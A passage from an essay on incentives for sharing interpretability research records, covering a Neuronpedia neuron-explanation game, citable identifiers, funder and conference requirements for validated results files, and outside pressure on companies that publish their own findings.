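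Credit also motivates people to contribute, at least for a while. In an early Neuronpedia game, players wrote explanations of neurons and were rewarded through leaderboards, collectibles and an item shop. Half of the explanations submitted scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, so it is unclear how long the players would have stayed. Professional researchers would want a different reward, such as a permanent identifier that others can cite when they reuse a dictionary or a failed replication.

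Funders and publishers can require compliance with a standard. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for work on deceptive behaviour in AI models. A funder of that size could withhold the last payment until the project submitted a results file that passed a validator. Conferences could ask for the same file at submission. They would have to run the check themselves, because genomics journals required the MIAME reporting standard and many of their papers still left out the data.

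Such conditions have little effect on companies that pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites. Pressure on these companies would have to come from customers, auditors or regulators who refuse to rely on an internal finding without a complete record.
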